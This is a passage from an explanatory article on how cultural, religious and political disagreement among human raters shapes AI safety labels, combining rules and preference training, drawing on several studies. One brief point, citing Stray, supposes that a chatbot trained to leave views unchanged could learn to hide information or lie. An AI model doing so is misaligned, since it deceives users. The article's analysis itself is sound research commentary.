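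The quadrants are also crude. They give everyone from a country the same position on the map, so a secular academic from Delhi and a devout farmer from Bihar both count as traditional. One quadrant can combine Orthodox European countries with Confucian East Asian ones. For these reasons, the team calls its results a rough estimate.

### Moral values behind the national differences

The people who rated the comments in D3CODE also answered a questionnaire about their moral values, so researchers can check whether values explain the national differences. Davani, Díaz and colleagues analysed the answers of about 4,300 participants from eight world regions in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). Each participant rated 40 comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then said how much they agreed with 36 statements about six moral concerns, including care (avoiding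 harm to others), loyalty, authority and purity (avoiding physical and spiritual contamination).

On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Half of the participants read a definition of extremely offensive language before they started. The regional differences were smaller among them but did not disappear.

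Two of the six moral concerns, care and purity, helped to explain the regional differences. People whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 of a point more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05. The effects are small, and people filled in the questionnaire after rating the comments, which may have influenced their answers. Still, the results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from people's moral concerns rather than carelessness.

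The same analysis weakens the case for using countries to represent values. A country's average score on care or purity did not significantly predict its ratings, but a person's distance from that average did. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions, so much of any legitimate disagreement is between people in the same country. This agrees with the evidence that background is a weak predictor of how a given person will rate.

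Davani and colleagues also found that regions disagreed most over comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation, even more than over comments picked because earlier raters were split on them. In one of the most divisive comments, the writer asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Most raters called it offensive in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America, but most did not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, Oceania and the region that includes China.

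This split does not simply follow religious lines. A reader could object to the comment because it condemns gay people or because it raises doubts about God's law, and North American and Arab raters may have objected for opposite reasons. The ratings show only that they objected, so agreement between two groups can hide a moral disagreement. Disagreement between groups can also come from noise.

### Local raters with written standards

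If right answers differ between countries, a company could ask local people to judge answers by local standards. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tried this in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Local teams wrote short questions and paired them with pictures, so that the problem appears only when someone sees both. For example, "Should I gift this?" comes with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as a phrase for attending a funeral, so the gift is taboo.

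Three bilingual raters who had lived in the country then judged each AI answer twice, once for safety and once for cultural appropriateness. An answer was unsafe if it encouraged physical danger, other material harm or something illegal there, and inappropriate if it did not respect local customs or religious values. An answer that recommends the clock is safe but inappropriate. An answer that recommends packing an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore is unsafe, because importing one is illegal there. The raters had a set of written standards for borderline cases.

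This separates questions of fact from questions of custom, which a single harm rating combines. Whether Singapore bans e-cigarettes is a question of fact about local law, and a rater who gets it wrong has made a mistake. The clock example involves a custom, and an outsider who has never heard of it is poorly placed to judge but not biased.

Parrish and colleagues measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In South Korea, where different people rated the English and Korean questions, it was above 0.9 for English and about 0.5 for Korean. Local raters with written standards therefore do not always agree, even when judging by one country's customs.

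Where raters disagreed, Parrish and colleagues took the majority's label, so a local minority can still be outvoted. This could easily happen in the Indian pool, given its religious make-up. All eight raters for Hindi and Tamil were Hindu, while the four for Indian English were two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. In Singapore, the team recruited Malay and Tamil speakers but no group of Chinese Singaporeans, and it has no record of the raters' religion. The team acknowledges that a pool like this builds in the biases of the groups it includes.

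### Questions with factual answers

The most obvious objection is that many safety questions have right answers. People who think a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe are mistaken, whatever their culture. Most defenders of legitimate disagreement can accept this. They can limit their claim to questions of offence, respect and fairness, and agree that a group's ratings can be biased on questions of fact.

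The two kinds of question are hard to tell apart because one rating often depends on both. One approach is to give raters more information and see whether they converge. Resnick and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives moved closer together on political news after searching for evidence, so part of their original disagreement must have been about the facts.

*ModelCitizens* offers a similar comparison for toxic language. Raters judged posts about eight groups, first alone and then within a conversation invented by a language model. With the conversation added, the judgements of group members and outsiders moved closer together on posts about Asian and Black people, but further apart on posts about the other six groups. Missing context can't easily explain a gap that widens when context is added, although the invented comments also gave raters more to disagree about.

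### Prejudice and the judgement of the people targeted

A harder objection is that some consistent differences between groups come from prejudice. Sap and colleagues found that Americans with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. That difference is stable and follows from sincerely held values, so it passes the tests meant to identify legitimate disagreement.

The same problem occurs between countries. One of the culturally sensitive posts that Saakyan and colleagues identified congratulates Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters called it hateful, while only 1 of 5 did in the secular, survival quadrant. The score treats this post the same way as the comment about the Catholic Church. It can identify an item that divides cultures, but it doesn't show whether one side is indifferent to harm.

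One reply is to describe the differences without ranking them. Davani and colleagues say they do not advocate treating any culture's labels as more "correct". They add that if a group tends to find more content offensive, this does not necessarily mean that moderation rules should differ for that group. Researchers can consistently hold this position, but a company has to show or withhold an answer, and either choice favours somebody's standard.

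Another reply is to give priority to the people the content is about, as *ModelCitizens* does explicitly. *ModelCitizens* had 828 Americans on Prolific rate 6,822 posts, with three raters from the group in question and three outsiders for each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and the paper used the group members' ratings as the correct labels. The raters were asked whether a post would be toxic to the group, not whether they personally found it toxic, and members of a group can reasonably claim to know more about what would be toxic to it. This makes it possible to reject a bigot's rating without claiming that every question of offence has a universal answer.

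Much of the 27.5% disagreement could be noise, because each majority comes from only three raters. Even if every member and outsider had the same 20% chance of calling a post toxic, the two majorities would disagree 19% of the time. But noise can't explain why outsiders were stricter overall, though they were more lenient about posts on Asian people. Using raters from the targeted group would therefore often make labels more lenient.

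One problem with giving priority to the targets is that members of a group disagree with each other. In *ModelCitizens*, agreement among raters was only moderate, with an alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. The rule also becomes more contentious when the target is an institution. If Muslims should decide whether a post is toxic to Muslims, Catholics could claim the same right over the comment about their Church. But that comment criticizes the institution, and its author might be a Catholic who wants the Church to reform.

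A company that always sided with whichever group saw harm would suppress criticism like this. Saakyan and colleagues warn that such a policy could make chatbots refuse too many requests and amount to censorship. They suggest targeted changes for the places where people will use a model. That might work for the clock and the e-cigarette, but it is harder to apply to the comment about the Church, because Catholics and their critics often live in the same country. D3CODE has no record of raters' religion, so we can't tell how many of the five people who objected to the comment, or of the eight who didn't, were Catholic.

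## Whether the combining rule removes bias or adds it

A company that labels an answer "unsafe" whenever any group objects is using a combining rule. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of raters, because opposing biases cancel under some rules and add up under others.

Suppose five left-leaning and five right-leaning raters judge three chatbot answers. Four left-leaning raters and no right-leaning ones flag answer A as unsafe. Four right-leaning raters and no left-leaning ones flag answer B. Three raters on each side flag answer C.

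| An answer is unsafe if it gets flags from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| most of the ten raters | safe | safe | unsafe |
| any rater | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| most of either group | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| most of both groups | safe | safe | unsafe |

Under a majority vote, the left's objections to A and the right's objections to B both disappear, because in each case the other side saw no problem. If an objection from one rater or one group is enough, the company labels as unsafe everything that either side dislikes. The search for items that only one cultural quadrant considers unsafe used a version of the rule that one group's objection is enough.

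No rule gives a good result for A and B, because one label has to serve both groups. If the company labels A safe, the result is a missed harm, since four in five left-leaning raters objected to A. If it labels A unsafe and trains the chatbot to avoid such answers, right-leaning users get a needless refusal. The first and last rules in the table lead to missed harms on A and B, and the other two lead to needless refusals.

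Majority vote also depends on the mix of raters. If the pool has 70 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning people, and each group flags at the same rates as before, A gets 56 flags, B gets 24 and C gets 60. A majority vote now labels A unsafe and B safe. The labels from the two rules that count the groups separately don't change, but to use those rules the company has to know each rater's politics and decide which groups count.

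Noise is a serious problem if one flag is enough. If each rater mistakenly flags a harmless answer 5% of the time, at least one of ten raters will flag it 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 will do so 99% of the time, so adding raters makes this rule worse. The either-group rule has a milder version of the problem. If each rater has a 20% chance of flagging an acceptable answer, a majority of a five-person group will flag it about 6% of the time. With ten such groups, there is a 45% chance that at least one will have a majority against the answer. With 25 raters in each of the ten groups, that chance falls below 1%.

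The last two rules in the table differ only when the groups disagree. If one group objects to an answer and the other clears it, the company restricts the answer under the either-group rule and allows it under the both-groups rule.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across a divide

The best-known rule that requires agreement between opposing sides is the one behind Community Notes. On X, formerly Twitter, users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. When Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, a note needed "helpful" votes from 84% of its raters. In March 2022 the company switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people with different viewpoints. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that Twitter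 announced the switch publicly and showed raters a banner about it. Raters therefore knew the rule had changed, and some may have rated differently as a result.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the method. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

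μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if they are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint and leniency, and X uses it alone to decide whether to show the note.

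The algorithm estimates each rater's position on the line from the ratings, without party labels, so people who usually agree end up close together. It chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 for μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore attributes a note's support to viewpoint whenever it can, so i_n is high only when viewpoint can't explain the support. A note with a score of at least 0.40 appears under the post. A note at −0.08 or below counts as "not helpful", and anything in between "needs more ratings".

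The table gives scores for three invented notes with ten ratings each. It assumes that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, left-leaning raters are at −1 on the line, and right-leaning raters are at +1.

| "Helpful" ratings | Share | Under the 84% rule | Score (i_n) | Under bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 on the left, 0 of 1 on the right | 90% | shown | 0.29 | not shown |
| 10 of 10 on the left, no raters on the right | 100% | shown | 0.13 | not shown |
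| 4 of 5 on the left, 4 of 5 on the right | 80% | not shown | 0.59 | shown |

Everyone who rated the second note supported it, but it has the lowest score. Since nobody on the right rated it, its viewpoint could explain all of that support, and the penalties favour that explanation. Bridging can therefore correct for a lopsided set of raters, which an ordinary vote can't.

The algorithm runs twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and raters whose own notes scored poorly. In the original data, these filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. They are meant to exclude careless or hostile raters, but they may also exclude sincere people whose views differ from the consensus.

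Twitter tested the method by showing users misleading tweets with or without notes. In a survey from December 2021, notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by the new method made them 41% less likely. Republicans also found the new method's notes more helpful by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. However, Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, used the same survey to choose between several algorithms, so the results for the one they chose are probably somewhat inflated. In a new survey in April 2022, the method's notes made people 26% less likely to agree with the tweet, although the team had set a lower minimum score for notes in that survey than on the site.

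### Accurate notes that never appear

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that only 8.9% of notes written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI earned "helpful" status between September 2025 and March 2026. Most of the others never got enough ratings, so the low figures don't show that partisan disagreement blocked them. Notes are also slow to appear. Fortune (2025) reported that the average time to publication had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, still too long for a false story that spreads in hours.

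Accurate notes on divisive topics are better evidence about the rule. A 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited in *Community Notes* (2025), found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation did not get enough agreement to be published. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a post with 4.6 million views that falsely claimed a challenger had received none of 24,000 votes. People and AI systems submitted over 50 notes to correct it. The notes had plenty of ratings, but none reached consensus.

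Such notes are in the same position as answer A. One side's raters support the correction and the other side's don't, so the algorithm treats it as partisan whether or not it is true. Bridging therefore lets either party block an accurate note as well as a slanted one. Published notes are often less political. *The trust-consensus paradox*, by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that about half of the notes applied to roughly 27,000 posts were about soft news such as culture and lifestyle. It also found that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes, perhaps partly because so few partisan ones are published.

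Published notes can disappear if later ratings break the consensus. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), this happens more often on high-stakes topics, and more often to notes on posts by left-leaning authors than by right-leaning ones. A rule that treats both sides alike can therefore have unequal effects, though the difference might also reflect the kinds of posts each side writes.

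Raters can exploit the rule as well. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 simulated datasets in which the researchers knew which notes were helpful. In the worst cases, raters who coordinated against helpful notes of a particular slant suppressed nearly all of those notes.

Another weakness is that bridging places raters on a single line of viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues used one line because adding a second reduced the typical prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073 in their small early dataset. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reconstructed the system at full scale and found a second dimension that, when learned from one set of topics, also predicted ratings on others. Two people with the same politics can differ, for example, in how much they trust health agencies and official statistics. If a company used bridging for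 safety ratings and its single line separated left from right, an answer might pass as acceptable to both sides while dividing religious raters from secular ones.

### Maximum equal approval

X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot usually has to give some answer to a political question. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes choosing that answer by "maximum equal approval". Researchers ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others. The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible.

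In this invented example, researchers compare three answers to a question about gun control.

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 41% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Answer 1 has the highest average, but Stray's rule selects answer 2. Answer 3 is as balanced as answer 2 but has less support. Unlike the Community Notes algorithm, this rule has no fixed cut-off, so it always selects an answer, even on topics where no answer is popular with both sides.

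Under the rule, people also answer an easier question than whether they agree. A supporter of gun control can disagree with half of an answer and still accept that it describes both positions fairly.

Stray rejects the alternative of training a chatbot to have no effect on people's political views, because it would learn to stop people from changing their minds, even by hiding information or lying. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray argues that this shift alone doesn't prove bias, because good arguments should persuade people. It would be a problem if the models had persuaded them by leaving out relevant facts or perspectives.

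Maximum equal approval requires somebody to decide what counts as a side. If believers in a conspiracy theory count as one, they have as much influence as any other side, however few they are, and can lower the score of every accurate answer. People could also falsely call a fair answer unfair to try to get one that favours them. And an answer can satisfy both sides while being wrong. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result and recommends it as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge.

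### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object to majority vote because it overrides minorities without anyone having decided that it should. Their method lets a developer choose explicitly whose judgement counts by filling the seats of an imaginary jury, for example with six women and six men, or with four conservatives, four liberals and four independents.

The jurors are real people from an existing dataset, but a model uses each person's past ratings and recorded traits to predict how they would rate the new comment. The software then draws people at random to fill the seats, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with many juries of the same composition. The verdict is the median of those averages.

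Churchgoers rated the joke about the priest 2.5 on average and people with no religion rated it 1.0, so the jury's verdict would depend on how many of the 12 seats each group had. With two churchgoers and ten people with no religion, the expected verdict would be 1.25. With six churchgoers it would be 1.75, and with 12 it would be 2.5. Averaging the jurors' ratings still lets opposing biases cancel, but the developer decides how much weight each group gets by allocating the seats.

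Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments, using the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. The moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times as much representation as they had in the dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. Their juries reached a different verdict from a standard classifier on 14% of comments. Most of the differences were on contentious subjects such as racism and suicide, while verdicts on harmless comments and obvious slurs seldom differed.

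The 14% shows that composition can matter even though a rater's background is a weak predictor of any one rating. It doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because there was no agreed standard to compare them with. Some of the changes may also have come from using a different model rather than different people. The model's predictions of individual ratings missed by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one prediction for everybody. That is a clear improvement, but the error is still large enough to matter for borderline comments. Predictions may also be less reliable for groups with few members in the dataset, who are often the people a developer most wants to add.

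The method can vary the jury with the subject, for example by seating religious people when a comment is about religion. It can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. If replacing one White conservative with one Black liberal reverses it, the label depends heavily on who is on the jury.

### Asking raters to predict the other side

In vicarious rating, researchers ask raters to judge an item themselves and to predict how members of another group would judge it. If left-leaning raters could accurately predict how right-leaning ones would judge an item, a company with few conservatives in its pool could still apply a rule that requires majorities on both sides.

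Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, examined how well this works for political groups. The data were 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Democrats, Republicans and independents said whether each comment offended them and then predicted whether it would offend the other groups.

Independents predicted Republicans' ratings better than Democrats did, and Democrats' ratings better than Republicans did, but they were still not very accurate. When Pandita and colleagues compared independents' most common prediction for each comment with Republicans' most common rating, agreement was 0.354 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A company that used these predictions in place of Republican raters would get many labels wrong.

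Republicans agreed with each other more when they predicted Democrats' reactions than when they gave their own. They may have shared a stereotype of what offends Democrats, so agreement among predictions isn't a sign that they are right. Independents are also unlikely to help much with religion or culture, where there may be no middle group that understands both sides.

### The voting rule inside preference training

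Training a reward model on comparisons applies a combining rule, even if the company never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another available answer. The name comes from a voting system in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat on each ballot.

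Suppose 100 people compare three replies to the request for a joke about a priest: the gambling joke, the milder joke about long sermons, and a refusal. The 60 people with no religion rank the gambling joke first, the sermon joke second and the refusal last. The other 40 are churchgoers, who rank the sermon joke first, the refusal second and the gambling joke last.

| Reply | Wins against the other joke | Wins against the refusal | Average |
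|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling joke | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sermon joke | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | – | – | 20% |

The refusal's average comes from beating the gambling joke 40% of the time and never beating the sermon joke. A majority prefers the gambling joke to either alternative, but the reward model scores the sermon joke highest because nobody ranks it last. Here the Borda count protects the minority by favouring a compromise.

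That protection depends on which replies the company includes. Without the refusal, the gambling joke wins 60–40. The company can therefore change which reply the chatbot learns to give by adding or removing one that would lose anyway.

Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 60 people with no religion pretend to prefer the refusal to the sermon joke, the sermon joke beats the refusal only 79% of the time. Its average falls to 59.5%, and the gambling joke, which the 21 like best, wins even though they didn't lie about it.

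Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10 points. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so that answer scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The same could happen when most raters find an answer slightly more entertaining and a religious minority finds it deeply offensive.

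Asking for ratings on a scale and averaging them would give strong feelings more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a small group with extreme preferences could then determine the result. They also prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to work out average benefit, however many the company collects. The two methods rank answers the same way if raters' differences amount to similar random noise on every answer, but that is unlikely on topics that divide them by religion or politics.

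The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers and a reward model flexible enough to fit them all. Real training only approximates these conditions, and how majority labels and individual ratings affect the finished model is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A company could then choose answers by the low end of the range, which would steer the chatbot away from answers that some people strongly dislike. This resembles the either-group rule and, like that rule, would probably lead to more needless refusals.

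### How OpenAI handled public disagreement

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company dealt with such disagreements. OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to rank four answers to each of five to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. It wanted to compare their preferences with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

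OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is only as reliable as the model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The average could also hide one group that disagreed much more often than the others.

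OpenAI's researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers weighed the crowd's preferences against the company's safety policy and risks that the survey couldn't capture, such as mass manipulation. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list some of the outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Allowing erotica for adults had substantial support too, but OpenAI postponed it until it had better safeguards.

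The survey was therefore advisory. That allowed OpenAI to consider harms that people ranking single answers had no reason to think about. But participants could not overrule the company, and it did not check the final proposals with them.

A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria behind people's preferences. Each criterion is a statement about what an answer should do, which participants rated from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). In the full version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people all give a criterion +4, its weight is 4 × 2, or 8. If eight give it +10 and eight give it −10, the ratings cancel and its weight is zero, the same as for a criterion that nobody cares about, so the weight doesn't show that people disagreed.

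A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their pool, and that there is no single correct way to combine preferences. In one request, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. Under the four criteria, the chatbot should stay neutral and avoid personal opinions, but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would probably not consider that affirmation neutral.

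## Whether rater bias reaches the trained model

Chatbot users never see the raters' labels, so rater bias affects them only if training carries it into the chatbot's answers. Other parts of training could weaken that bias. The chatbot starts from a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the company usually adds example answers that follow its own rules. Two experiments tested how much raters' politics affect a model's answers by training copies of the same models on feedback from different political groups.

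### Models trained on liberal and conservative ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About 54% of the raters placed themselves on the liberal side and 19% on the conservative side.

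All the requests concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety training, which the team sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. The raters were therefore judging answers that covered a narrow, contentious subject and were much cruder than those a commercial chatbot would normally give.

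Conservatives had 1.27 times the odds of liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. If 40% of liberals agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, about 46% of conservatives would. Conservatives also rated the answers as more sensitive (odds ratio 1.28), but did not differ significantly from liberals on toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness. The team tested 14 traits on each of the five qualities, so chance alone could produce about one result as strong as the one for emotional awareness.

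Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven small open models on liberals' and on conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better-rated and worse-rated answers without a reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each trained model's answers as emotionally aware (1) or not (0). The models trained on liberals' ratings averaged 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', or about five more "aware" answers in every hundred, and were no more or less toxic. In a similar comparison by gender, models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's.

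So a difference between groups of raters can carry over into the trained model, even with little data. The sample included only 208 conservatives, who could have supplied at most 1,040 ratings of emotional awareness.

It is less clear what the models learned. Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. If conservatives had only added half a point to every answer, the better-rated answer in each pair would have stayed the same, so the extra half point would not have affected DPO training. The two groups probably also ranked some answers differently, or one group's ratings were noisier.

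The gap could also come from the grader, GPT-4o-mini. Its idea of emotional awareness may be closer to liberals' than to conservatives', which would lead it to favour models trained by liberals. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them on average. Because the sample was so small, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the check couldn't show whether conservatives would have agreed as often. If conservatives had scored the finished models, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

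### Why majority vote did worse in training

In the same study, the method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the choice between women's and men's ratings did. Ali and colleagues combined toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on the results. The table shows how much each method lowered the average toxicity score compared with the untrained models.

| How the team combined the ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
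|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 0.158 |
| Picked one rater at random | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement among raters contains a useful signal, which majority vote discards. But keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as much data, since each answer had 3.1 raters on average, and they did not report a comparison with equal amounts of data.

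The result for averaging suggests that the amount of data isn't the main reason. Averaging leaves one label per answer, as majority vote does, but it achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating. The amount of data probably does explain the poor result for unanimous answers, because raters disagreed on about 85% of answers and the team had to discard those.

The success of averaging also weakens the argument about disagreement, because an average hides disagreement too. A simpler explanation is that majority vote works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 4, no rating is the most common, and the team's rule picks one at random. Three raters whose scores were spread evenly over the scale would all give different scores 48% of the time. Majority vote would then often amount to picking a random rater, and those two methods did get similar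 results. If this explanation is right, averaging helped because it reduced noise, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether majority vote suppressed the views of a political or religious minority.

### Feedback from simulated partisans

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) asked their trained models about politics, which Ali and colleagues had not done, but they used simulated raters. They took 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had answered very differently, and a model wrote eight candidate answers to each. A simulated Democrat then chose the candidate most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular, and a simulated Republican did the same with Republicans' answers.

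Törnberg and colleagues used DPO to train two copies of each model, one on feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback from an audience that was 90% Republican. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
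| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than its partner's. If the direction were random, a given model would have a 3% chance of this result in all five of its runs.

The effect could also spread to subjects missing from the feedback. When the team removed all training questions on one area, such as foreign policy, and tested the models on it, the two copies of Qwen still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt format. Political differences carried over less reliably in the other two models. A company therefore can't assume that removing politically sensitive subjects from rating tasks will keep raters' politics out of the model's answers on those subjects.

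These percentages depend heavily on how intensively the team trained the models. With half as many passes through the data and a third of the learning rate, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and those of Mistral on 3.8%. Chance could also explain some of the differences, because two copies trained on the same audience might not give identical answers. The main experiment did not include such a pair.

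A smaller test comes close to one. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B, the team gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

In the last row, both copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% roughly measures how far chance alone can separate two copies of this model. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily change, but the decline is steep and steady.

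The test suggests that combining feedback from both parties stops a model from adopting one party's preferences. It does not show that the resulting model is neutral, because both copies would learn any bias the parties share.

### What simulated raters can and cannot show

Simulated feedback lets researchers change the political mix of the raters while holding everything else constant. Törnberg and colleagues gave the Democratic and Republican audiences the same questions and candidate answers. With real raters, differences in age, education or care might also have affected the result.

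Simulated partisans are far more uniform than real ones. Suppose 60% of real Democrats and 40% of real Republicans favour answer A over answer B. In an audience that is 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, 58% would choose A (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). In the simulated audience with the same mix, every Democrat prefers A and every Republican prefers B, so 90% choose A. The standard formula for preference training would put A ahead by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, with the simulated audience and by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, with the real one. The experiment therefore exaggerates the signal a model would get from real partisans. Its 90–10 split adds to the exaggeration, because it is more lopsided than the crowd pools researchers have documented.

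The simulated raters were also stating opinions on policy, whereas someone judging whether an answer is harmful may follow written guidelines or care more about its tone than its politics. Törnberg and colleagues present the design as a test of whether the mechanism can work. The results are good evidence that it can, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

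A politically lopsided audience is most plausible when companies train their models on data from their own users. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In a simulation by Törnberg's team, small political differences between models grew when each model learned from its own users and largely disappeared when all the models learned from everyone. However, the simulated users chose only by political fit, while real users also care about price and quality.

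Even balanced feedback may not produce a single neutral model. In another test, the team trained models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback and included the user's party in each request. Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on 3% to 4%. A model that learns to tell the two groups apart can keep both biases, even if they cancel out on average. The team ran this test once per model, so the difference between Mistral and Qwen may not be reliable.

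### Whether raters explain the left lean of deployed models

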